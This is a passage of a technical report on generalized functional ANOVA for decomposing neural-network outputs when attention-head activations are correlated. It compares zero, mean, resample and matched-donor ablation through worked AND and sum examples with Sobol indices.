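# Generalized functional ANOVA for correlated network activations

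## What is being decomposed, and why correlation matters

Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) splits a function of several variables into a constant, main effects and interactions. A main effect depends on one variable. An interaction depends on two or more and cannot be written as a sum of functions of fewer variables. This statistical method can also be applied to neural networks. Suppose two attention heads in a language model (units that carry information from one position in a text to another) tend to be active on the same inputs. Researchers want to know how much each head contributes to the model's output alone, and how much the two contribute only together. Standard functional ANOVA gives an exact answer for heads that switch on and off independently of each other, but heads in a real network rarely do, because they all respond to the same text.

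### Components, outputs and ablations

A component is any part of a network whose activation an experimenter can replace, such as an attention head or an MLP layer (the feed-forward block that follows attention). Its activation is the value it produces on a given input, usually a vector.

The decomposition also needs a single number as the output, commonly a logit difference. A logit is the raw score a language model gives to a candidate next word. For example, given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and Mary hands an apple to someone not yet named, the small model GPT-2 completes it with "John". The logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is how much higher the model scores the correct name.

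Researchers ablate a component to find out what it does. They run the model on an input, replace the component's activation with another value, and let everything downstream compute as usual. Ablation methods differ in which replacement value they use.

- Zero ablation puts in zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little to performance.
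- Mean ablation puts in the component's average activation over a reference dataset.
- Resample ablation puts in the activation that the component has on another input, the donor, which the experimenter draws at random.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Resample ablation replaces the deviation with one from another input, so the head's output still varies but no longer depends on the current input.

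The choice of replacement changes the measured importance a great deal. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt a model, by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information that "spoofs" later computation. To isolate the effect of deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the Mary-and-John task, the damage from that constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from the older methods is due to spoofing.

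The measured effect of an ablation also depends on where one overwrites the activation. An attention layer computes its heads separately and then mixes them with an output projection. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims* (2026) compared zeroing a head before that projection with the shortcut of zeroing the head's nominal channels afterwards. On a controlled copying task, the per-head effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The shortcut removes a mixture of all the heads, which is not a component in the sense used here.

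### The decomposition for independent variables

Let $f(X_1, \dots, X_d)$ be the output as a function of $d$ activations. Functional ANOVA writes it with one term for each subset $S$ of the variables:

$$f(X) = \sum_{S} f_S(X_S) = f_\emptyset + \sum_i f_i(X_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(X_i, X_j) + \dots$$

When the variables are independent, each term has a formula, which Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, give as an alternating sum of conditional expectations:

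$$f_S(X_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_T]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f \mid X_T]$ is the average output when the variables in $T$ have given values and the rest vary. For two variables $A$ and $B$, the constant term is the overall average, $\mathbb{E}[f]$. The main effect of $A$ is $\mathbb{E}[f \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[f]$, which is how much knowing $A$ shifts the expected output, and the main effect of $B$ has the same form. The interaction is the remainder, $f - \mathbb{E}[f \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid B] + \mathbb{E}[f]$.

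Each term built this way averages to zero over any one of its own variables, with the others held fixed. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, defines the decomposition by these zero-average conditions and derives the formulas from them.

Now suppose each head is either on (1) or off (0), each is on for 40% of inputs independently of the other, and the output is $f = AB$. This is a logical AND, so the pair adds one unit to the logit difference only when both heads are on. The average output is $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. Given $A$, the expected output is $0.4A$, so the main effect of $A$ is $0.4(A - 0.4)$, a line with slope 0.40. The interaction is $(A - 0.4)(B - 0.4)$.

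| A | B | Probability | Output | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.24 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

An AND has main effects even though neither head changes the output unless the other is on, because a main effect averages over the other head's states. Switching $A$ on raises the output by one unit in the 40% of cases where $B$ is on, which gives $A$'s main effect its slope.

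When the inputs are independent, the variances of the terms add up to the variance of the output. In the example, each main effect has variance 0.0384 and the interaction has 0.0576, for a total of 0.1344. Dividing each variance by the total gives the Sobol indices, which are never negative and sum to 1. They are 28.6% for each head alone and 42.9% for the interaction.

Sobol′ also defines a total index for a variable, the sum of the indices of every term that contains it. For head $A$ that is 28.6% plus 42.9%, or about 71.4%. An equivalent formula resembles an ablation experiment: the total index is half the average squared change in the output when one variable is resampled and the others are held fixed, divided by the output variance. In the example, resampling $A$ changes the output only if $B$ is on (probability 0.4) and the donor's value of $A$ differs from the original (probability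 0.48). Half of $0.4 \times 0.48$ is 0.096, and dividing by 0.1344 again gives 71.4%. The average squared effect of resampling a single head therefore combines its main effect with its interactions, and separating them requires further runs in which other heads change too.

A more basic reason to use resampling is that, when the heads are independent, it gives the average that the decomposition needs. If we hold $A$ fixed and resample $B$ many times, the mean output converges to $\mathbb{E}[f \mid A]$. Owen (2012), in *Sampling to understand high dimensional functions*, calls inputs combined in this way "Frankenpoints". Mean ablation can fail to give this average. For example, if the network implements the AND by outputting 1 when $A + B$ exceeds 1.5, mean ablation sets $B$ to 0.4, a value that the head never takes. The sum then never exceeds 1.4, so head $A$ appears to have no effect, whereas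 resampling gives the correct $0.4A$. Li and Janson's objection about spoofing still applies to measuring lost information, but functional ANOVA requires an average over the values that a component actually takes.

The split also depends on the distribution as much as on the function. If each head is on with probability $p$, the interaction's share of the variance for an AND is $(1-p)/(1+p)$, which is 42.9% at $p = 0.4$, a third at $p = 0.5$, and above 80% at $p = 0.1$. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that at $p = 0.5$, AND and OR have the same interaction up to its sign, a scaled exclusive-or. The two functions otherwise differ only in the constant. It is therefore a mistake to call an interaction "AND-like" from its interaction term alone.

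The full expansion is infeasible for models with many components. A model with 144 heads has $2^{144}$ subsets of heads, more than $10^{43}$, but only 10,296 pairs. The method is therefore practical only where low-order terms account for most of the variance. Owen reports one encouraging case, a neural network with six inputs, in which main effects accounted for about 80% of the variance and main effects plus pairs for about 98%. This result does not directly apply to the heads of a language model, because it concerns the inputs of a small network, sampled independently.

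### Two kinds of orthogonality

Two terms are orthogonal when their product averages to zero over the distribution of the variables. Every term except the constant has mean zero, so two non-constant terms are orthogonal exactly when their covariance is zero.

*Mutual orthogonality* means that $\mathbb{E}[f_S f_T] = 0$ whenever $S \neq T$. The variance formula depends on this property because squaring the expansion produces a cross-product for every pair of different terms, and mutual orthogonality makes the expectation of each one zero. The property holds when the variables are independent. If $S$ and $T$ differ, one of them contains a variable that the other lacks. Averaging over that variable first, with the others fixed, gives zero for the term that contains it, and therefore for the product. This argument fails when the variables are dependent, because fixing the others then changes the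 distribution of the variable being averaged over.

The average product of the AND's two main effects is $0.16 \times (P(\text{both on}) - 0.16)$. This is zero when the heads are independent, because they are then both on for 16% of inputs. When the heads fire together more often than that, their main effects have positive covariance, and some of the output variance can't be assigned to either head alone.

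*Hierarchical orthogonality* is a weaker condition. It requires each term $f_S$ to have zero average product with every function of a strict subset of its own variables. The interaction between $A$ and $B$ must therefore be orthogonal to any function of $A$ alone or $B$ alone. The two main effects need not be orthogonal to each other, since neither $\{A\}$ nor $\{B\}$ contains the other. Generalized functional ANOVA is the decomposition that satisfies this condition when the variables are dependent. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011) point out in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* that the output variance then becomes a sum that includes covariances between terms.

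### Why activations are correlated

One source of correlation is the shared input. A head that responds to names and a head that responds to repeated words will both be active on a sentence that mentions Mary twice, even if neither influences the other.

The other source of correlation is how the components are connected. Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, a running sum from which later components take their input. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) explains how this affects ablation. An attention head uses the previous layer's output to compute its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which determine what it copies. Zeroing one head therefore changes all three in every later layer. The paper also tried a gentler method, which records all the attention weights on a first run and holds them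 fixed during ablation on a second run, so that only the values can change. In its experiments, both methods gave similar results.

An ablation that ignores these dependencies can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones above it. In its experiments, the submodel extracted using zero ablation needed more components to keep its performance. Resampling uses only real activations but can have the same problem, because two activations that each occur in ordinary use may never occur together. Li and Janson call this a form of spoofing, in which the replacement contradicts the information in the untouched components and later activations may become incoherent.

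Another difficulty remains whichever ablation we choose. Li and Janson note that the values of internal components are often "deterministically related", which is stronger than correlated. Suppose heads $A$ and $B$ were on for exactly the same inputs. Then $A$, $B$ and $AB$ would be equal on every ordinary input, and we could not distinguish a main effect of $A$ from an interaction, however much ordinary data we had. Correlated heads fall between this case and independence.

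### Where the method comes from

Owen's history begins with Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 study of potato varieties and manures, which he illustrates with invented yields. One plot's yield of 151.8 kg is the sum of the overall average (123) and the effects of its manure (+19.4), its variety (−1.1), and their particular combination (+10.5). Hoeffding (1948), in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied averages of a function over all selections from a set of independent observations, and later authors trace the decomposition of general functions to that paper. Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, proved a theorem on splitting a function into "summands of different dimensions" and proposed a way to estimate sensitivities by random sampling.

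All of this assumed independence, and the method for removing that assumption came from regression. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, estimated functions as sums of terms in at most $d$ variables each, and showed that the rate of convergence depends on $d$ and the smoothness of the terms, but not on the total number of variables. According to Ferrere and colleagues, that paper already used the principle of hierarchical orthogonality implicitly, and Huang (1998) made it explicit in *Projection estimation in multiple regression with application to functional ANOVA models*. In 2007 Giles Hooker reformulated the construction as a constrained optimization problem, intending it for machine-learned functions, and named it generalized functional ANOVA.

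Computation has lagged behind the theory. In his 2012 lectures, Owen lists dependent variables as the "grand challenge" of the field, and *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still describes computing the decomposition as a difficult and open problem, with closed formulas only for independent inputs. Ferrere and colleagues have since made progress by giving an explicit set of building blocks for the terms. Their result covers continuous variables on a bounded box, with a joint density that stays above some positive constant, so that every combination of values has a real chance of occurring. Network activations may not meet this condition when one component computes its activations from another's.

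## Setting up the experiment: components, output and donor inputs

Functional ANOVA needs a function of several variables and a probability distribution for those variables. With a network, the experimenter supplies both. The function depends on which components they overwrite and which inputs, called recipients, they run the network on, while the distribution depends on how they choose the donor inputs.

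### The output as a function of activations

Suppose the experimenter lists $d$ components to study. Let $Y(x, a)$ be the output when the network runs on recipient $x$ with the listed components set to the values $a = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$, while everything unlisted computes as usual. Li and Janson write single-component ablations in the same way. The function to decompose is the average over recipients:

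$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}_x[\,Y(x, a)\,]$$

To evaluate $f$ at one point, the experimenter fixes $a$, runs the network on many recipients with the listed components set to $a$, and averages the outputs. The choice of recipients must not depend on $a$. The mix of recipients is then the same for every value of $a$, so a difference between two values of $f$ can only come from the listed components.

Averaging over recipients can hide effects that differ in sign between them. Suppose the output is the logit difference in favour of the recipient's correct name, and a head's activation carries the name "John". Setting the head to that activation raises the output on recipients whose answer is John and lowers it on recipients whose answer is Mary, so the average may show no effect. One can instead decompose $Y(x, a)$ separately for each recipient and average afterwards. Because the decomposition is linear,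 the averaged terms equal the terms of $f$, but the averaged variances can be larger than the variances of those terms. The excess measures how much cancelled in the average over recipients.

The measured effect also depends on the kind of recipient. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) compares two experiments on the Mary-and-John task. One inserts a head's activation from a prompt with three unrelated names into a run on a normal prompt, and the other does the reverse. For one head in GPT-2, the measured effect was almost nine times larger in the second experiment, because a head's effect depends on the activations in the rest of the network. An experimenter therefore has to say which recipients $f$ averages over.

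### The running example

This experiment uses the same two heads as the previous section. Each is still on for 40% of inputs, but they now tend to fire together. On ordinary inputs, both are on with probability 0.3, only $A$ with probability 0.1, only $B$ with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.5. Their correlation is 0.58. The output is still the logical AND, $f = AB$, and nothing else in the network affects it. The average output on ordinary inputs is now 0.30, up from 0.16 for independent heads.

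### Why regression on recorded activations is not a substitute

Fitting a regression to activations and outputs recorded on ordinary inputs, with no interventions, would misattribute the effects of unlisted components to the listed components they correlate with. It would, however, take less compute than intervening.

Suppose the experimenter lists only head $A$. When $A$ is on, $B$ is also on in 0.3/0.4 = 75% of cases, so the recorded output averages 0.75 with $A$ on and 0 with $A$ off, which gives a regression slope of 0.75. If the experimenter instead switches $A$ on for every recipient and leaves $B$ as it was, the output is 1 only for the 40% of recipients in which $B$ is on, so the interventional slope is 0.40. The regression slope is 0.35 higher because $B$ is on more often when $A$ is on.

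Adding $B$ to the list solves the problem here, but another unlisted component can cause it again. Suppose a third head, $C$, reads the input directly and is on exactly when $A$ and $B$ are both on, and the output copies $C$ and ignores $A$ and $B$. A regression on $A$ and $B$ would fit the output perfectly with an $AB$ term and show a strong interaction. But under intervention, $f(a, b)$ is 0.30 whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. More data would not help, because the error comes from omitting $C$.

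Listing every component avoids the omission, but a regression on all of them could not separate their effects, because activations in a network nearly determine one another (see the previous section).

### Components in different layers

If $B$ is in a later layer than $A$ and reads $A$'s output, changing $A$ may also change $B$. The experimenter always *sets* a listed component, overwriting whatever value it would have computed. An unlisted component can be *recomputed*, so that it responds to the change in $A$, or *frozen* at its value in the recipient's unmodified run.

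Whether the choice changes the answer depends on why the heads fire together. Suppose again that only $A$ is on the list. If the heads fire together because both respond to the same feature of the input, switching $A$ on doesn't change $B$, and the average output is 0.40 whether $B$ is recomputed or frozen. If they fire together only because $A$ drives $B$, recomputing $B$ gives 0.75, which is $A$'s total effect, including the part that passes through $B$. Freezing $B$ gives 0.40, which is $A$'s direct effect. The recorded probabilities are the same in both cases, which is another reason to intervene.

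In a real transformer, the indirect part can be most of the effect. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the output of an early MLP layer in GPT-2, then reset the late attention and MLP layers to their original outputs at the same position. The reset removed 82% of the mean squared change in the output. Freezing those late layers from the start would therefore have hidden most of the early layer's effect.

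The definition of $f$ in this report follows the usual practice in resample ablation, which is to set everything listed and recompute everything else. An experimenter who replaces $A$ and wants to leave a listed $B$ unchanged therefore has to overwrite $B$ with its own recorded value. Otherwise $B$ will recompute in response to $A$, and the run will evaluate $f$ at a different point from the one intended.

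Once both heads are on the list and their values are set, the wiring between them no longer affects $f$. It only affects how often each combination of values occurs on ordinary inputs.

### Switches and activation values

Two different sets of variables can go into a functional ANOVA of a patching experiment, and they have different statistical properties.

One set consists of on/off switches that record which components the experimenter patched. Switch $s_i$ is 1 if component $i$ takes its activation from a donor and 0 if it keeps the recipient's. The experimenter sets the switches and can make them independent by running every combination equally often or by flipping a coin for each component. Standard functional ANOVA then applies to the output as a function of the switches, no matter how correlated the activations are.

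Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a related expansion for a fixed recipient and a single donor. The drop in output from patching a set of components equals the sum of the drops from patching each one alone, plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components. Suppose the recipient has both heads on and the donor has both off. Patching $A$ or $B$ alone lowers the output by one unit. Patching both also lowers it by one unit, because there was only one to lose. The single drops sum to 2, so the interaction is −1. Their expansion measures each single effect against the unpatched run, whereas ANOVA averages over the other switches. For two components, however, both compute the interaction from the same combination of four outputs.

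The other set of variables consists of the activation values themselves, here whether each head is on or off. These are the dependent ones.

An interaction between switches is different from an interaction between activations. For two on/off components, the *interaction contrast* is $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$, which is 1 for an AND. We can compute the same contrast for the switches, using the output averaged over many random pairs of recipient and donor. The average output is 0.30 with nothing patched and 0.16 with either head patched alone. It returns to 0.30 when both heads are patched from the same donor, because the two activations are then a natural pair. The switch interaction is therefore $0.30 - 0.16 - 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.28$.

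If each head has its own donor, the average with both patched is 0.16, and the switch interaction falls to 0.14. If the heads were independent on ordinary inputs, all four averages would be 0.16 and the switch interaction would be zero. The network computes an AND in all three cases. An average switch interaction therefore depends on both the interaction in the function and the correlation in the data, and a value of zero does not show that the components act separately. To learn how the output depends on the components' activations, one has to decompose $f$ over activation values and account for the statistical dependence between them.

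### The distribution that each donor rule produces

$f$ is defined for any value of $a$, but the decomposition requires values that the components actually take, and donor inputs supply them. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, Redwood Research's 2022 method for testing explanations of neural networks, gives another reason to avoid zeros. A network trained with dropout (randomly switching off parts during training) may have a backup that takes over when a module outputs zero, so zeroing that module could make it look useless.

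Drawing donors at random settles the distribution of each component separately. How components *share* donors settles their joint distribution.

**Joint resampling** takes all the listed activations from one real donor input, so they follow the natural distribution and keep all correlations among them.

**Independent resampling** takes each activation from its own donor. Each component keeps its own distribution, but the correlations disappear, which gives the product distribution.

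| A | B | Output | Joint resampling (natural) | Independent resampling (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Average output | | | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Output variance | | | 0.21 | 0.1344 |

Most ablation studies use **subset resampling**, in which the experimenter takes the ablated subset's activations from one donor and leaves the other listed components at the recipient's values. This preserves dependence within the ablated subset and within the kept group, but removes it between them. With three heads, for example, taking $A$ and $B$ from one donor and keeping $C$ preserves the dependence between $A$ and $B$ but removes their dependence on $C$. With only two heads, replacing $A$ and keeping $B$ gives the full product distribution, so the combination of $A$ off and $B$ on appears in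 24% of runs, compared with 10% of ordinary inputs.

Subset resampling can also introduce the same bias that affects regression, because the kept activations come from the recipient and so still match its unlisted components. Averaging the runs in which $C$ happens to be on therefore averages over recipients that naturally switch $C$ on, rather than over all recipients as the definition of $f$ requires. The experimenter can remove this bias by recording the kept values from one input and inserting them, together with the donor's values, into a third, unrelated recipient. The correction makes no difference in the running example, because nothing unlisted affects the output.

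Similar rules exist for removing input features, such as the columns of a table or the pixels of an image. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, classified 26 explanation methods partly by how they remove features. QII draws each removed feature separately from its own distribution, which corresponds to giving each component its own donor. KernelSHAP draws the removed features together, which corresponds to using one donor for the ablated subset. SAGE and the conditional permutation test draw them from their distribution given the remaining features, which corresponds to choosing a donor whose activations resemble the recipient's.

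### Should unimportant activations share a donor?

The *Causal scrubbing* appendix has the most direct discussion of sharing donors inside a network. The method tests an explanation of some behaviour by making all the replacements that the explanation permits. If an activation is unimportant under the explanation, the method replaces it with one from a random input. If an activation matters only through some feature under the explanation, the replacement comes from an input with the same value of that feature. If the explanation is good, these replacements should preserve the model's performance.

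The appendix considers a case with four unimportant activations. Two of them, R and S, feed one important part of the network, and the other two, X and Y, feed another. One donor input could supply all four activations, each pair could have its own donor, or each activation could have its own. The researchers consider all three experiments reasonable, though they test slightly different hypotheses. Using more donors tests a more specific hypothesis because it permits strictly more replacements, and it can also make the remaining correlations easier to reason about. By default, the researchers use one donor per pair, but they allow an explanation to require that all unimportant activations share one.

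The researchers give two reasons for not sampling every node separately. First, the procedure is not well defined, because one can always rewrite a network as an equivalent one with different nodes. If an experimenter treats one head as two half-heads whose outputs add up, the network computes the same thing, but the halves can now come from different donors. Second, they want the inputs to each part of the network to be "somewhat reasonable" and to keep some of the correlations found in training, although they are not sure which ones matter. Someone who began with fully separate sampling would soon have to add claims about what must be sampled together to keep the model's loss from becoming very high.

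Both reasons apply to functional ANOVA. The product distribution depends on how the experimenter divides the network into components, so a finer division removes more correlation and can change the size of every term. Joint resampling avoids this problem for the list as a whole, because one donor supplies the same activations however the experimenter divides them.

Using separate donors can understate damage to a model as well as exaggerate it, so an experimenter cannot assume it is the cautious choice. The appendix describes an error term that an experimenter splits into two parts and samples independently. The errors partly average out, so the model seems to perform better than it does. If each part was half of the original error, the variance of the error falls by half.

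The appendix proves that causal scrubbing draws the network's inputs from the most random (highest-entropy) distribution that preserves the joint distribution of the values entering each node of the explanation. Independent resampling, which gives the product distribution, preserves only the distribution of each component alone. One of the researchers later wrote, in a comment on the original *Causal scrubbing* post, that the method in effect measures how good the model would be without any correlations except those that the explanation names. In the same comment, the researcher admitted to being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the resulting numbers. They are hard to interpret partly because they depend both on what the network computes and on which correlations the sampling removed.

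### Random and matched donors

An experimenter can also choose a *matched* donor, which agrees with the recipient on the components left in place. This donor supplies a value of $A$ that naturally occurs alongside the recipient's $B$. In the running example, using a matched donor instead of a random one makes a meaningful difference.

If the heads are independent, half the mean squared change in output when $A$ is resampled alone gives the total Sobol index of $A$. Resampling $A$ can change the output only if the recipient has $B$ on.

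With a random donor, $A$ is on 40% of the time. Both heads are on in 30% of recipients, and the donor switches $A$ off in these with probability 0.6, which changes the output in 18% of all runs. Only $B$ is on in another 10%, and the donor switches $A$ on in these with probability 0.4, which changes the output in another 4% of runs. The output therefore changes in 22% of runs, and half of that is 0.110.

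If the donor is matched on $B$, its $A$ is on 75% of the time when $B$ is on. The donor now switches $A$ off in $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$ of runs and on in $0.1 \times 0.75 = 0.075$ of runs, so the output changes in 15% of runs. Half of that is 0.075.

Random donors turn the AND off much more often than they turn it on, so they lower the average output from 0.30 to 0.16, while matched donors leave it at 0.30. This drop accounts for 0.0245 of the 0.035 gap. The remaining 0.0105 arises because $A$ varies more among random donors than among inputs with $B$ on. The matched figure of 0.075 is exactly the average output variance that remains once $B$ is known, so it measures what $A$ adds once $B$ is known. The random figure also includes the effect of separating two heads that usually agree.

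Covert and colleagues favour conditional sampling for input features because, they argue, it is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Li and Janson's observation that activations nearly determine one another raises a serious objection to using it for internal components. If $A$ and $B$ always agreed, every donor matched on $B$ would supply the recipient's own value of $A$, and the measured effect would be zero even though the network uses $A$, whereas a random donor would give an effect of 0.12. The more components an experimenter matches on, the closer real activations come to this case. Li and Janson also distinguish *total* ablation, in which the replacement is independent of the recipient, from *partial* ablation, in which it can still carry information about the recipient. Using matched donors is partial ablation, so it does not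 show how the model would perform without the component's information.

Exact matches are also impossible when activations are long vectors of real numbers, so Guo and colleagues use an approximation. For each recipient, they draw the donor from the ten most similar prompts, judging similarity by the output and by how strongly each layer contributes to it directly. They describe this as an approximate conditional distribution. They also bound the distance between their index and an ideal Sobol index under the product distribution. The bound grows with the error in imitating a true resample and with the dependence among activations, and matching reduces only the imitation error.

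In the running example, the matched figure is 35.7% of the output variance on ordinary inputs (0.21), and the random figure is 52.4%. The ideal index under the product distribution is 71.4%, as in the previous section. Better matching moves the estimate further from the ideal index here because the estimate and the index measure different things.

The size of this gap varies in practice. In a small artificial network that Guo and colleagues built with strong dependence between its two blocks, the index was about 0.01 with closely matched donors and above 1 with random ones. An index above 1 is impossible under either the natural or the product distribution alone, so they treat it as a warning of unnatural combinations of activations. In GPT-2, on a factual recall task, they found little difference between matched and random donors. The dependence may have done little harm there, or their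 similarity measure may have been too coarse to preserve it.

### Which rule suits which question

Joint resampling weights each combination of activations by how often it occurs, so it suits questions about ordinary use, such as how much of the variation in $f$ on real inputs comes from each head and how much from their combination. However, under joint resampling the terms of the standard decomposition are no longer orthogonal, so the analysis requires the generalized version.

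Independent resampling suits questions about the function itself, such as whether the network would compute an AND even if the heads did not tend to fire together. Standard ANOVA and Sobol indices apply without modification. Each combination of activations is weighted by the product of its components' separate frequencies, even if the combination rarely or never occurs in practice, so the experimenter should check that the network behaves sensibly on such combinations.

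An experimenter studying a group of components as a unit, for example to test whether a proposed circuit can do a task without the rest of the network, would naturally use one donor for the whole ablated group. This keeps the group's activations consistent with one another and breaks only their link to the circuit. Matched donors suit the narrower question of what a component contributes beyond those left in place. A small effect with matched donors can mean either that the network does not use the component or that the other components already determine its value, so experimenters who use matched donors should also run random ones.

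## How the standard decomposition fails on correlated activations

If an analyst applied the conditional-expectation formula for independent variables to runs from joint resampling, which follow the natural distribution, the terms would no longer separate what each head does from what the two do together. The formula could still be computed, because conditional averages exist whether or not the heads are independent, and the terms would still add up to the output in every state.

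### The AND under its natural distribution

On ordinary inputs, the running example's output $f = AB$ has average 0.30 and variance 0.21.

When $A$ is on, $B$ is also on in 0.3/0.4 of cases, so $\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=1] = 0.75$. When $A$ is off, the output is always 0, so $\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=0] = 0$. Subtracting the overall average of 0.30 gives $A$ a main effect of 0.45 when it is on and −0.30 when it is off. Head $B$ has the same values by symmetry, and the two-head term is what remains of $f$ after subtracting the overall average and both main effects.

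| A | B | Probability | Output | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Two-head term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The variance of $A$'s main effect is $0.4 \times 0.45^2 + 0.6 \times 0.30^2 = 0.135$, which is 64.3% of the output variance. Head $B$'s main effect has the same share. The two shares sum to 128.6%, which leaves −28.6% for the interaction.

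A variance can't be negative, so −28.6% is not the variance of the two-head term. Computed directly from the last column, that variance is 0.0975, or 46.4% of the output variance, and the three shares then sum to 175%. Subtraction and direct computation agree when the heads are independent. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) proves that under dependence the result of subtraction also includes covariances between the terms. Here those covariances total −75.0% of the output variance, which reduces the share from 46.4% to −28.6%.

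Chastaing and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation. Their output was $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ with correlated inputs, and the classical indices were 0.64, 0.65 and 0.41, which sum to 1.7. The 0.41 appears to be the two-variable term's own variance, since subtracting the other two indices from 1 would have given −0.29.

The 64.3% is meaningful by itself as the share of the variance that can be predicted from $A$ alone, and some importance measures use this share deliberately. But the figures for $A$ and $B$ are not separate parts of one total, because much of the variance that can be predicted from $A$ can also be predicted from $B$. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) therefore describes the information in such indices as redundant.

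### Which orthogonality fails

When activations are correlated, the terms cannot be mutually orthogonal, however they are computed. A main effect of $A$ must depend only on $A$ and average to zero. Since head $A$ is either on or off, the only such functions are multiples of $A - 0.4$. Likewise, the main effect of $B$ is a multiple of $B - 0.4$. The average product of $A - 0.4$ and $B - 0.4$ is $0.30 - 0.16 = 0.14$, so the two main effects covary unless one is zero.

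The standard formula also loses hierarchical orthogonality, and this loss is avoidable. If the two-head term were orthogonal to every function of $A$, it would average zero over the inputs with $A$ on, and again over those with $A$ off. When $A$ is on, its average is

$$0.75 \times (-0.20) + 0.25 \times (-0.45) = -0.2625,$$

and when $A$ is off it is 0.175. Someone who knew only the state of $A$ could therefore partly predict the supposed interaction.

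The −0.2625 arises because the formula subtracts $B$'s main effect after subtracting $\mathbb{E}[f \mid A]$ from $f$, which already removes everything that $A$ predicts. When $A$ is on, $B$'s main effect averages $0.75 \times 0.45 - 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.2625$, so subtracting it puts information about $A$ back into the remainder. With independent heads, $B$'s main effect averages zero whether $A$ is on or off, so subtracting it does not reintroduce this information.

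In *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023) show that, under mild conditions on the dependence, the alternating sum of conditional expectations produces the hierarchically orthogonal terms for every function if and only if the variables are mutually independent. When the variables are dependent, the formula can still be correct for particular functions. For instance, it is correct if the average output is the same whatever the state of either head alone, because there are then no main effects to subtract.

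*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) describes mutual orthogonality as a consequence of independence, not a condition the analyst imposes. For correlated activations, generalized functional ANOVA therefore imposes hierarchical orthogonality directly, but it cannot in general restore mutual orthogonality.

Rahman (2014), in *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, replaces the classical zero-average condition with a weaker one. The classical condition requires a term to average to zero over any one of its variables under that variable's marginal distribution. The weaker condition uses the joint distribution of all the term's variables, so the term averages to zero over one variable given the values of the others.

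With three heads there are seven non-constant terms, which form 21 pairs. The weaker condition guarantees orthogonality for the 12 nested pairs, in which one term's heads are a subset of the other's, but not for the other nine. Those nine include the main effects of $A$ and $B$, the main effect of $A$ and the interaction $BC$, and the interactions $AB$ and $AC$. With ten heads, only about 11% of the pairs are nested, so most of the possible covariances remain.

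### A false interaction from an additive function

The formula mismeasures the interaction in an AND, and it can also create an interaction where none exists, as it does for the sum $f = A + B$. Each head adds one unit to the output regardless of the other, so the interaction contrast is $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$.

The average output is 0.80. When $A$ is on, $B$ is on in 75% of cases, so the expected output is 1.75. When $A$ is off, $B$ is on in one sixth of cases, so the expected output is 0.167. The main effect of $A$ is therefore 0.95 when it is on and −0.633 when it is off, and $B$ has the same main effect.

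| A | B | Output | Constant | Main effect of A | Main effect of B | Two-head term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.633 | −0.633 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.950 | −0.633 | −0.117 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | −0.633 | 0.950 | −0.117 |
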